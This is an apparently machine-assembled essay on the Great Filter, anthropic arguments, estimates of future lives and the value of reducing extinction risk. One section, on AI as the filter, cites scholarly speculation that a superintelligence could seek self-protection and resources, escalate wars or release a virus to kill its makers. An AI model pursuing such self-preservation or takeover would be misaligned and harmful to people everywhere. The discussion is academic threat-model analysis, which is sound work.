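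- Free expeditions settle other stars, and humanity passes the filter.
- A catastrophe is so severe that no new civilisation arises in the half billion years that he thinks the Earth has left for advanced life.
- Expeditions leave, but the Earth keeps permanent control of them. Hanson thinks this would be extremely hard to arrange.
- A world government lasts indefinitely and lets nobody leave.

The last becomes easier once technology stops advancing, because the government no longer has to adapt to anything new.

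However, the government would have to last for hundreds of millions of years, and no human state has lasted more than a few thousand. If it fell, the next civilisation could try to expand, just as one could after a nuclear war. Hanson replies that the same trends would produce another such government. But every collapse would also give somebody a chance to leave, and one successful expedition would be enough. Governments would also have to prevent expansion from almost every other planet with a civilisation. World government could plausibly explain a few factors of ten in the filter, but it is a much less plausible explanation for twenty.

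Civilisations might also stay small because only those that stop growing last. Wilman and colleagues calculate that if our energy use kept rising by 2.6% a year, the waste heat alone would start to warm the planet by 2250. A stable population could live well on 75 gigajoules per person per year, a constant supply of about 2.4 kilowatts each. Even at several times today's population, it could meet its needs with the equivalent of solar panels on less than 10% of the land. Such a civilisation might never build anything we could detect. This still leaves unexplained why no civilisation ever chose to grow. One suggestion is that those that try to grow exponentially across the galaxy run out of resources and collapse first.

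Whether filters like these are existential catastrophes depends on how one values expansion. *Singleton*, a blog post, argues that a world government would make nuclear war and pandemics easier to prevent, but that a stable tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be an existential risk. A kind and fair world government that banned only starships would be a catastrophe only if value keeps growing with resources. If value levels off, such a government might be worth having for the protection it offers.

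The chance that a civilisation becomes visible, *q*, is roughly *s* × *e*, where *s* is the chance that it survives and *e* is the chance that a survivor expands. A *q* of one in a million could mean that only one civilisation in a million survives and every survivor expands, or that 99% survive and almost all of them stay at home.

### Artificial intelligence as the filter

Nearly every civilisation could easily encounter AI, since any species with computers might try to build machines more capable than itself. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that AI could be the filter. AI improves quickly because it mostly depends on computation and data, while space travel advances slowly because it needs energy and materials and must cope with a harsh environment. A civilisation would therefore usually develop superintelligence,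 meaning AI that far surpasses its makers, while still living on one planet. Even before then, it might hand military decisions to AI systems that turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. Or the superintelligence might regard its makers as a waste of energy and space, and release a virus to kill them.

Garrett suggests that technological civilisations therefore last only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, the number of civilisations sending radio signals in our galaxy is about 0.01 times their lifetime in years, so there would be one or two.

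Bailey identifies AI as a candidate for the filter by ruling out other threats. Bailey argues that natural disasters are too rare, climate change is slow enough for a civilisation to respond, and deterrence has held back nuclear war. Bailey then draws on Bostrom's ideas that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that almost any such goal would give it a reason to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources. AI systems might therefore compete with us much as our ancestors competed with the Neanderthals.

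But an AI that acquires resources also has a reason to leave its planet. Hanson remarked in passing that the coming disaster could not be an unfriendly superintelligence, because we would be able to see it. Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, develops the point by arguing that machines that take over a galaxy have passed the filter, whatever happened to their builders. If many civilisations had ended this way, we should see their AIs spreading, or those AIs should already have killed us.

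Garrett's own figures make the problem worse, because they imply that a new civilisation appears in our galaxy about once a century. If that rate had held for the past five billion years, there would have been 50 million of them. Short lifetimes explain why we don't hear their radio signals, since so few would be sending at the same time as us, but not why none of them left behind an AI that spread. Garrett points out that machines would be especially well suited to space travel, so the theory works only if the AIs die as well. A nuclear war might destroy both a civilisation and its AIs, but a virus could kill the makers and leave the AIs running. The idea that superintelligences would also endanger themselves is more speculative, according to Wilman and colleagues.

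Some AI catastrophes do escape the objection:

- A war run by AI systems could destroy the power stations and factories that the systems themselves depended on.
- An AI might be able to kill its makers but unable to maintain its own hardware, and so break down soon afterwards.
- An AI might have goals that it could satisfy completely at home.
- A government might use AI to make itself permanent and forbid expansion. Hanson expects the trend towards such a government to continue even if human-level AI systems come to dominate society.
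- Self-copying probes might spread in secret and destroy young civilisations wherever they found them. Wilman and colleagues note that this "deadly probes" scenario fits all the evidence. Alexander doubts it, on the grounds that a superintelligent civilisation should be able to detect such threats and neutralise them.

The first four would still have to happen almost every time. If AI systems usually perished with their makers but one in a thousand went on to expand, AI would account for only a factor of a thousand of the filter.

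How much we can conclude from the silence also depends on how fast an AI expands. If one set out towards us from a million light years away at half the speed of light, it would arrive a million years after the first light from its departure, so we would have plenty of time to notice it. At 99% of the speed of light, it would arrive only about 10,000 years after that light. We could be looking at the sky only from a place that no such AI had reached, so the silence is weaker evidence against very fast expanders than against slow ones. Very fast expanders still could not be the filter, because they do expand.

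None of this is evidence that AI is safe. If 90% of civilisations at our stage lost control to an AI that expands, and the other 10% kept control and expanded themselves, *q* would be 1, and an empty sky would mean that civilisations at our stage are extremely rare. The same would be true if the percentages were swapped. Our prospects would be very different in the two cases, but astronomers couldn't tell them apart by the silence. Lewis accepts this, and gives the example of a universe where a planet has one chance in 10^100 of producing intelligent life, which then has one chance in ten of surviving the development of AI. The blog post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* presents the silence as reassuring. A reader objected similarly that we see no civilisations that survived either, so the obvious conclusion is that we are the first in the region we can see.

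The silence does rule out the combination of a large filter ahead and a high risk from an AI that expands. The economist Miller, in *When two existential risks are better than one*, finds that strong evidence for both dangers may therefore be better news than strong evidence for only one. In an invented example, three possibilities are equally likely: we are safe, a filter lies ahead that nobody survives, or we face an AI danger that half of civilisations survive. We then find evidence that is ten times as likely if there is a filter ahead as if there isn't, and our chance of survival drops to 12.5%. If we then find equally strong evidence for the AI danger, our chance rises to about 29%, because the new evidence makes the deadlier possibility less likely.

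### What our own existence might tell us

The silence alone is only weak evidence that the filter lies ahead, but Katja Grace argues that our existence makes the evidence much stronger. Her argument relies on the self-indication assumption, the principle that you should treat your existence as evidence for possibilities that contain more observers. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands tails and two if it lands heads. If you know only this and that you exist, then under the self-indication assumption heads is twice as likely as tails. Many people think the two are still equally likely.

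In *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead*, Grace imagines a universe with three planets and three stages of life. We are at the middle stage. One planet always reaches the last stage, but the filter could be in any of three places.

| Where the filter lies | Planets that reach stage 1 | Planets that reach stage 2 (ours) | Planets that reach stage 3 | Total population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
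| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The three possibilities start out equally likely. We exist, so we multiply the probability of each by its population, which gives odds of 3 : 5 : 7. We also know that we are at stage 2, so only the planets at that stage count, and the odds become 1 : 1 : 3. The probability that the filter lies ahead of us has risen from one third to three fifths. With a million planets instead of three, the odds would be 1 : 1 : 1,000,000, and we could be almost certain that it lies ahead.

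In Verendel and Häggström's formula, *p* is the probability that a potentially life-supporting planet develops a civilisation at our level, and *q* is the probability that such a civilisation goes on to become visible across the universe. The self-indication assumption favours a high *p*, because more planets then produce observers like us. Since we see no other civilisations, a high *p* means a low *q*.

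Grace's thesis, *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter*, compares three rival principles for reasoning about one's own place in the world. Under one of them, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you had been picked at random from all the observers of your kind who ever exist. Grace finds that all three imply a greater risk of human extinction than we would otherwise expect, although the self-sampling assumption gives different results for some values.

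Some people reject the self-indication assumption because it makes us confident about the size of the population without any ordinary evidence. But even those who accept it may not have to accept Grace's conclusion. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* grants the assumption for the sake of argument. A civilisation with advanced computers could simulate enormous numbers of people with experiences like ours. Suppose that in one universe a million planets reach our stage and then fail, with ten billion people on each, or 10^16 people in total. In another, a single civilisation succeeds and simulates 10^20 people who believe they live in the early twenty-first century. The self-indication assumption favours the second universe by 10,000 to 1. We would then probably be simulated, and the empty sky, as part of the simulation, would tell us little about where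 the filter lies in the world outside.

This objection replaces one startling conclusion with another, and nobody has to accept either. But it does show that the argument for a late filter depends on leaving out the possibilities with the most observers, which is odd because the argument rests entirely on favouring possibilities with many observers.

### If nearly everyone who tried has failed

If the filter lies ahead, knowing about it may not help us. In *Future Filter Fatalism*, Shulman (2012) explains why with a story philosophers call Death in Damascus. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight. Death finds him there and explains that the appointment had always been in Aleppo, because Death had predicted how he would react to the warning.

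A late filter means that almost all civilisations at our stage fail, whatever they try. If we adopt some plan for avoiding the filter, many others have probably adopted it too, and it didn't save them. Suppose that one civilisation in a million gets through. If half of all civilisations try a plan, it can work for at most two in a million of those that try it. If only ten in a million try it, it could work for as many as one in ten. Shulman therefore concludes that common advantages, such as knowing about the Great Filter, cannot be enough. We would need a plan that was good and extremely unusual, perhaps because some fluke had made it possible only for us.

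Whether it is worth trying anyway depends partly on which decision theory you accept. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act with the best expected outcome given that you do it, so it counts all the evidence your choice provides about the world. *Causal decision theory* recommends the act whose effects you expect to be best, and ignores evidence the act provides about things it cannot change.

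Under evidential decision theory, the man in Damascus may as well stay and save the cost of the camel, because he will almost certainly die in whichever city he chooses. Under causal decision theory, he should go wherever Death is less likely to be, because Death's appointment is already fixed. But this leaves him without a stable choice. As soon as he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death is waiting there, so Damascus seems safer. If he decides to stay, Aleppo seems safer.

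The same thing can happen with a plan to escape the filter. Suppose that getting through is worth a million units, the plan costs 1,000 units, and we think two possibilities equally likely before we consider our own choice:

- The plan is a neglected remedy. It works for 10% of those who try it, but only one civilisation in 100,000 does.
- The plan is a popular placebo. Half of all civilisations try it and it does nothing, though one civilisation in a million gets through by luck.

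Either way, about one civilisation in a million gets through. But civilisations adopt the plan 50,000 times as often in the placebo case, so on evidential decision theory our chance of getting through is only about three in a million if we adopt it, compared with about 0.3 in a million if we don't. The difference is worth 2.7 units, so the plan is not worth giving up 1,000 units for, though it would be worth giving up one.

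Under causal decision theory, we start from the even odds, since our choice cannot change whether the plan works. The plan adds about five percentage points to our chance of getting through, worth 50,000 units, so we should adopt it. But once we are sure we will adopt it, we have to treat that as evidence against it, and the plan looks worth only about two units. If we become sure we won't, the chance that it is a neglected remedy rises to about two thirds, and it looks worth about 67,000. We go back and forth like the man in Damascus, unless the plan requires so little that it is worth trying in every case.

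*Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* uses updateless decision theory, in which you choose the policy that works best across all the situations where someone like you would follow it. Civilisations like ours are more common in universes with late filters, so a cautious policy has more of its effects there. We could therefore act much as the self-indication assumption recommends without believing that we are probably doomed.

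The philosopher Andreas Mogensen finds a similar tension without using astronomical evidence. *Doomsday rings twice* considers the idea that we live at an unusually dangerous moment and that humanity will be safe for a very long time if it survives. That would make us some of the most important people who will ever live, which seems very unlikely in advance. If humanity is about to die out, we are not so exceptional, because far fewer people will come after us. In Mogensen's example, this reasoning lowers someone's confidence that humanity will survive from 95% to 1.9%. Mogensen avoids this gloomy prediction by becoming much less confident that we can affect the distant future, but that also removes much of the reason for trying to prevent extinction.

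### When a small chance is worth improving

All of these arguments affect what we should do by changing how much difference we expect our efforts to make. The difference that matters is the absolute change in *q*, the number of percentage points by which a programme raises our chance of getting through the filter. The table again assumes that getting through is worth a million units.

| Chance without the programme | Chance with the programme | Value added (units) |
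|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 1 |
| 10% | 20% | 100,000 |
| 90% | 99% | 90,000 |
| 1 in a million | 50% | about 500,000 |

Doubling a tiny chance of survival is worth very little. But a tiny chance can also rise a great deal, so if a single danger causes almost all the failures and we have a real means of removing it, the case for acting is as strong as it could be. Hanson's advice to be more careful the more of the filter remains is right in that situation, but Shulman's argument gives us reason to doubt that we are in it.

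The number of dangers that remain also matters. If there are three in a row and a civilisation has a 1% chance of getting past each, its chance of getting past all three is one in a million. Eliminating one danger raises this to one in 10,000, which adds 99 units of expected value if the future is worth a million units. If that danger had been the only one, eliminating it would have added 990,000. Each additional danger makes it less worthwhile to work on any of the others, unless we can deal with them together.

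The more the future could hold, the smaller the increase in humanity's chance of survival that is worth paying for. At Tarsney's rate for public health, $1 billion buys about ten million years of healthy life. A programme costing the same that raised humanity's chance of survival by one in a trillion would match this only if the future held ten billion people for a billion years, about as long as the Earth is likely to remain habitable. A smaller increase could be worth the money only if the future were larger than that and the extra size kept adding value.

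Few people are certain that the filter lies ahead, so fatalism does little to weaken the case for most ordinary efforts. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance of a filter so severe that a safety programme would achieve nothing, and a 90% chance that the programme would raise our chance of survival by five percentage points. The average gain is then 4.5 points, a tenth less than if we were sure the programme would work. To reduce its value by a factor of a thousand, we would have to be 99.9% sure that it was useless.

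If the filter is that surviving civilisations stay at home, it need not reduce the value of preventing extinction. In the earlier example, survival near home is worth 1,000 units and expansion would add another 999,000. If only one surviving civilisation in a million ever expands, a safety programme that raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90% still adds about 100 units, nearly all of them from life near home. A launch programme that doubles the chance of expansion adds less than one unit.

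## How large the future could be, from Earth to the reachable universe

About 100 billion people have lived so far. The number who could follow depends mainly on how much of the universe humanity uses. Estimates run from about 10^14 if humanity stays on Earth to more than 10^50 if it fills every galaxy it can reach. On the total view, which adds up the welfare in every life, these numbers determine how much a small reduction in extinction risk is worth and how much of that value depends on leaving Earth.

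### Life on Earth and around the Sun

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, begins with a humanity that never leaves Earth. Newberry expects it to last about a million years, judging by natural disasters and the lifespans of other species. The United Nations projects a population of 11 billion in 2100. If the population stayed at that level, with 11 billion lives per century, about 10^14 people would live in the next million years, a thousand times as many as have lived so far.

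Humanity might destroy itself much sooner, but Greaves and MacAskill (2021) point out in *The case for strong longtermism* that a 50% chance of having no future at all only halves the expected number of lives. A 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the expected number by a hundred. Species can also last much longer than a million years. Horseshoe crabs have survived for hundreds of millions of years, as *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* notes, and the Earth should remain habitable for about another billion. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom assumes that only a billion people live on Earth at a time, but for that whole billion years, which gives 10^16 lives.

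A civilisation could grow enormously without visiting another star. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth. Newberry scales up the Earth's population to match, which gives about 2 × 10^19 people at a time, most of them in artificial habitats in space. If a population of that size lasted for the roughly five billion years the Sun has left, there would be about 10^27 lives. All of these would count towards the value of survival within the solar system.

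Newberry also considers digital people, meaning conscious minds that run on computers. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If computers could run a mind on the same power, 1% of the Sun's output would support about 2 × 10^23 minds at a time, or 10^31 lives over five billion years. Nobody has shown that a computer can be conscious, though Greaves and MacAskill note that leading theories of the mind allow for it.

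### Why most galaxies are out of reach

The expansion of space limits how far a civilisation could travel beyond the solar system. Gravity holds galaxies together in groups and clusters, but the space between these is stretching, so the further away a galaxy is, the faster it recedes. In the standard model of cosmology, the stretching is speeding up because of dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. Ord (2021) works out the resulting limit on travel in *The Edges of Our Universe*.

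In the long run, the distances between clusters will double about every 12 billion years, which limits how far a signal sent today can ever reach. To see why, suppose that the distances already double at this rate, and that someone sends a light signal from Earth today. During the first doubling, the signal crosses a stretch of space that is 8.7 billion light years long today. By then clusters are twice as far apart, so during the second doubling it crosses a stretch that is only 4.3 billion light years long today, then 2.2 billion, and so on. However long the signal travels, the total never exceeds about 17 billion light years. Ord uses the actual rate of expansion, which has not yet settled into this pattern, and finds a limit of 16.5 billion light years.

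Nothing we send can ever reach a galaxy that is now further away than that. Astronomers can see regions that are now 46.4 billion light years away, because the light left them when the universe was young and they were much closer. The reachable universe is about 36% as wide as the observable universe, so it has less than 5% of the volume. It contains about 20 billion galaxies.

Published estimates of the number of stars in those galaxies range from 10^17 to 10^23. The lowest cannot be right for the whole region, because it would give each galaxy an average of only five million stars, and the Milky Way has at least 100 billion. Ord's range is 10^21 to 10^23, and 10^22 is a reasonable middle value.

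Real ships would be slower than light and reach fewer stars. At a steady tenth of the speed of light, a civilisation could travel a tenth as far as light and reach a thousandth of the volume, which contains about 10^19 stars. Its ships would have to keep accelerating, or stop and relaunch, to hold that speed, because the expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts.

The limit also depends on dark energy keeping the same density as space expands. If dark energy thinned out fast enough, travellers could eventually reach any number of galaxies. Ord doubts that this would give them unlimited resources, since most matter may decay before they arrive and other civilisations would claim much of the rest. If dark energy became denser, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and any civilisation would have far less time.

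### Counting the lives

The table applies the same assumptions to each region. Beyond the Earth, it assumes that each star supports 2 × 10^19 people for five billion years, or powers 2 × 10^23 digital minds for the same period with 1% of its light. On Earth, 1% of the sunlight powers about 87 trillion digital minds. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) provides the number of stars in the local supercluster, the large collection of galaxies around our own.

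| Region | Stars | How long life could last | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, with 11 billion people | – | 1 million years | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Earth, with 1 billion people | – | 1 billion years | 10^16 | 10^21 |
| Solar system | 1 | 5 billion years | 10^27 | 10^31 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10 trillion years | 10^38 | 10^42 |
| Local supercluster | 10^13 | 10 trillion years | 10^40 | 10^44 |
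| Reachable universe | 10^22 | 10 trillion years | 10^49 | 10^53 |

Stars will stop forming in roughly ten trillion years. The number of lives in the last three rows does not depend on that figure, because each star has a limited amount of fuel. A dim star burns for much longer than the Sun but supports fewer people at any one time.

Newberry's own biological figures are lower, at 10^36 lives for the Milky Way and 10^45 for the reachable universe. They contain an arithmetic error. Multiplying 2 × 10^19 people by 100 billion stars gives 2 × 10^30, but Newberry gives 10^25, and Greaves and MacAskill repeat it. Newberry also assumes that every star shines as brightly as the Sun for 2.5 trillion years, about 250 times as long as the Sun will last, which makes the figures too high. Correcting both errors raises the Milky Way estimate about a hundredfold.

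Where people live affects the size of the future much more than the number of stars does. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom counts only planets like the Earth. He assumes that one star in 1,000 has such a planet, and that a billion people live on it for a billion years. That averages 10^13 lives per star instead of 10^27. With 10^22 stars, the reachable universe would then hold 10^35 biological lives. Bostrom regards such figures as low. *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, suggests that people could live inside huge rotating cylinders in space, which would raise the total by many factors of ten. With digital minds, its estimate rises to 10^58 lives or more.

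### Why value in a finite universe may be finite

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the upper limit of value?*, argue that because the reachable universe is finite, the value we can create must be finite too. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 100,000 years, it would become 10^860 times as large, but in that time not even light could reach another large galaxy. Turning all the mass of our galaxy and its surroundings into human bodies would make about 4 × 10^40 people. Even if each of them produced a million dollars' worth of goods every year, their output would represent a return of only about 0.08% a year, over those 100,000 years, on everything humanity could invest today.

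The volume that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so growth at any fixed percentage will eventually outpace it.

Sandberg and Manheim also argue that value is limited even if it can grow without more matter, as when a better poem needs no more atoms than a worse one. A limited amount of space and mass can store only a limited amount of information, about 10^134 bits for the region within reach over the next 100,000 years. That region can therefore be in only a finite number of different states. If value depends on the state of the physical world, or on the judgements of physical brains, then some achievable state is the best, and it can be only finitely better than the others. Sandberg and Manheim accept that this argument could fail if physicists are wrong about something fundamental.

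On the total view, 20 billion similar galaxies full of happy people are worth 20 billion times as much as one. Physics limits how many galaxies a civilisation can reach, but each one adds as much value as the one before, even near the limit. That limit is so high that expansion could still be worth vastly more than anything humanity could do at home.

### Astronomical waste and the cost of delay

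In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom uses numbers like these to argue about what we should do now. Stars are shining on empty space, and their energy could have supported lives worth living. He estimates the loss for the local supercluster from three figures:

- The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
- A planet-sized computer powered by one star could carry out about 10^42 operations a second.
- Simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second.

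The number of minds that could run at once is therefore

10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38.

If each digital mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer for each second. Bostrom also estimates the loss without digital minds. If ten billion people could live around each star, 10^23 could be alive at once, and each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

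Bostrom concludes that we should develop technology as safely as possible rather than as fast as possible, because even a long delay wastes only a small part of what the future could hold. Suppose that expansion would give us a billion years of good lives among the stars. Starting ten million years late would lose 1% of those lives. Extinction would lose all of them, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point also saves 1% on average. Galaxies last for many billions of years, so lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

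Ord reaches a similar conclusion by calculating how many galaxies drift out of reach while we wait.

| Delay before leaving | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| A million years | 99.98% |
| Ten million years | 99.8% |
| A hundred million years | 98% |
| A billion years | about 80% |
| Ten billion years | about 20% |

About three galaxies become unreachable every year. That is an immense loss in absolute terms, but only about one part in five billion of the reachable total. Suppose a crash programme would let ships leave a century earlier but would raise the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. The programme would save about one fifty-millionth of the galaxies and lose about a thousandth of the expected future, which is 50,000 times as much.

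Stars would keep burning during the delay, but this may not waste much energy either. Less than 0.1% of a star's mass ever becomes starlight, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilisation that learned to use such sources could arrive late and still find most of the energy there. But in about 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies bound to ours by gravity will still be within reach.

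Safety has less of an advantage over speed on a person-affecting view, which gives weight only to people who exist now or will exist anyway. When Bostrom wrote, sudden extinction would have taken an average of about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. He considers that a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. If some people alive today could live long enough to benefit from space settlement, they would have far more to lose from extinction. They would also have a strong reason to want faster progress, because they could die during a delay of a century.

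### What survival is worth without expansion

We don't need any of these larger futures to make a case for preventing extinction. Bostrom's estimate for an Earth that stays habitable for a billion years is 10^16 lives. A programme that lowered the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save an average of

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives,

or a hundred million. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000. At that price, a hundred million lives would cost $400 billion, so on the total view the programme would be worth that much even if nobody ever left the Earth.

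The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that a reduction of 10^-8 is much harder to achieve than it sounds. To save all 10^16 lives, humanity has to survive for ten million centuries. If the risk were the same in every century, it would have to be below about two in a million per century to give humanity even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 10% or more for this century. Making one century slightly safer therefore has the value that Bostrom gives it only if the later centuries are very safe anyway.

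If one star in 1,000 has a habitable planet, the reachable universe contains 10^19 habitable planets. With the same assumptions as for the Earth, a billion people on each planet for a billion years, expansion adds 10^19 × 10^16 = 10^35 lives. How much this increases the value of the same 10^-8 reduction in risk depends on the chance that a surviving civilisation expands.

| Chance that survivors fill the reachable universe | Average number of lives saved |
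|---|---|
| 0 | 10^8 |
| 1 in 10^19 | 2 × 10^8 |
| 1 in a million | 10^21 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^26 |

On the total view, expansion accounts for most of the expected value of survival unless the chance of expansion is below about one in 10^19. If ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, the gain would be a thousand times smaller, but expansion would still account for most of the expected value if its chance were above one in 10^16.

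Preventing extinction may still matter more than launching ships, because only a civilisation that survives can expand. When nearly all the value lies in expansion, the earlier formula for the expected value of the future reduces to roughly *s* × *e* × *A*, where *s* is the chance of survival, *e* is the chance that survivors expand and *A* is the value that expansion adds. Another percentage point of *s* adds 1% of *e* × *A*, and another point of *e* adds 1% of *s* × *A*. If both chances are equally easy to raise, it is therefore better to raise the lower one.

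### Whether the numbers are too speculative

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sees no obvious flaw in Bostrom's argument and gives it some weight, but does not let it dominate his decisions. In *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, he objects that it depends on specific predictions about a distant future that are supported by little more than speculation. He also doubts that fully accepting the argument would change much, because doing good today can have large effects on the future too.

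Greaves and MacAskill reply that we know of no scientific obstacle to settling space, so it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that it won't happen. On their figures, even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10^32 to the expected number of future lives. This is unlikely to persuade Karnofsky, because the least certain scenario still determines the estimate.

Their better reply is to leave such scenarios out. They calculate the benefits of preventing extinction with three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The largest is 10^24, and the smallest is 10^14, which assumes that humanity never settles space or creates digital minds. The table shows how many lives each $100 spent on preventing extinction would save on average. The same $100 spent on bednets would save 0.025 lives.

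| Use of the money | With 10^24 future lives | With 10^18 | With 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's survey of large asteroids, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing the risk from superintelligent AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

With the smallest estimate, only the asteroid survey and work on AI, out of the four uses, are better than bednets. The survey has already found most of what it was looking for, and the figure for AI work has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They say there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much this work achieves. So even without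 the speculation about space, the comparison still depends on a good deal of speculation about how much the money can do.

The case is stronger if Earth's future holds 10^16 lives, as Bostrom assumes, because every number in the last column is then a hundred times larger. Preparing for pandemics then saves two lives per $100, 80 times as many as bednets, but searching for the remaining asteroids still saves fewer lives per $100 than bednets do.

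The same reply does not work as a defense of expansion, because if we leave out every future that involves travel between the stars, expansion adds no value by definition. Someone who shares Karnofsky's doubts could therefore spend heavily on preventing extinction, for the sake of people who may live on Earth, and see little reason to spend anything on starships.

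## How continuing extinction risk limits the value of survival

The largest estimates of future lives multiply a population by a length of time, which is only right if a civilisation that survives this century is sure to last until its stars burn out. Later centuries will have their own dangers, and if this background risk is high, the future is short on average.

### A constant risk in every century

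Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model devised by Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

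Thorstad uses 20% to represent pessimistic views of the risk this century. If every later century is just as dangerous, the expected values of successive centuries are 0.8*v*, 0.64*v*, 0.512*v* and so on, which add up to 4*v*. The whole future is then worth only four centuries like this one, however long the Sun lasts. At a risk of 0.1% per century, it would be worth 999*v*.

Now suppose that a safety programme removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*. A civilisation that survives gets the value of this century, *v*, plus an expected future of *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which makes *v*/*r* altogether. The programme therefore gains

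*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The answer does not depend on the starting level of risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half the value of a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk gives the programme more danger to remove but leaves less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even a programme that made this century completely safe would gain only *v*, the value of one century.

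That could still be worth a lot of money. If a century holds ten billion lives, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 10,000 lives on average. Saving that many with bednets would cost about $40 million at the earlier price. But the benefit is far smaller than people usually claim for preventing extinction.

A programme that lowers extinction risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point gains 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.005*v* if it is 20%.

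Programmes that reduce risk for longer gain more, though less than one might expect. Eliminating all risk for the next ten centuries gains 10*v*. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every future century would gain about 0.56*v*, and cutting it by 90% would gain 45*v*.

### If later centuries are worth more

A civilisation that grows could make each century worth more than the last. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation settling stars in every direction, century number *i* is worth *i*³ × *v*. Adding up all the centuries, each multiplied by the chance of reaching its end, gives

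*v*(1 − *r*)(*r*² − 6*r* + 6)/*r*⁴.

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 2,420*v*, about 600 times as much as without growth. The total is still finite because the chance of survival falls by a fifth every century, while a sphere's volume grows by a smaller percentage each time. The thirteenth century would be worth 2,197*v*, but humanity would have only about a 5.5% chance of surviving it. Later centuries add less and less to the total.

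*High risk, low reward* also considers slower growth, in which value rises in proportion to time or to its square. The table shows the gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk, in units of *v*.

| How value per century grows | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
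| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth makes preventing extinction more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger for people who think the risk is low. With cubic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.02% per century has over a billion times as much reason to reduce it by a tenth as someone who puts it at 20%.

These figures assume that expansion begins at once. At a risk of 20% per century, expansion adds 2,416*v* to the 4*v* that survival near home is worth. If humanity could not set out for another thousand years, its chance of lasting that long would be about 11%, and the added value of expansion would fall to about 260*v*. If it could not set out for 5,000 years, expansion would add only about 0.03*v*. A civilisation in constant danger therefore has little to gain from expansion that it cannot begin soon.

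Thorstad doubts that cubic growth is likely in any case. Most demographers expect the world's population to shrink, and cubic growth would require settlers to keep launching in all directions for many centuries.

### The time of perils

Many people who think that extinction risk is high now expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period the "time of perils": a civilisation discovers how to destroy itself, and either learns to control that power or dies. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, the future is worth

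0.8 × (*v* + 999*v*) = 800*v*.

Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. The programme then adds 20*v* to the value of the future, bringing it to 820*v*, compared with a gain of 0.1*v* if the risk never falls.

The gain shrinks quickly if the dangerous period lasts longer. The next table again shows the value, in units of *v*, of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% per century until the period ends. *High risk, low reward* gives all the columns except the first, which follows from the same formula.

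| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
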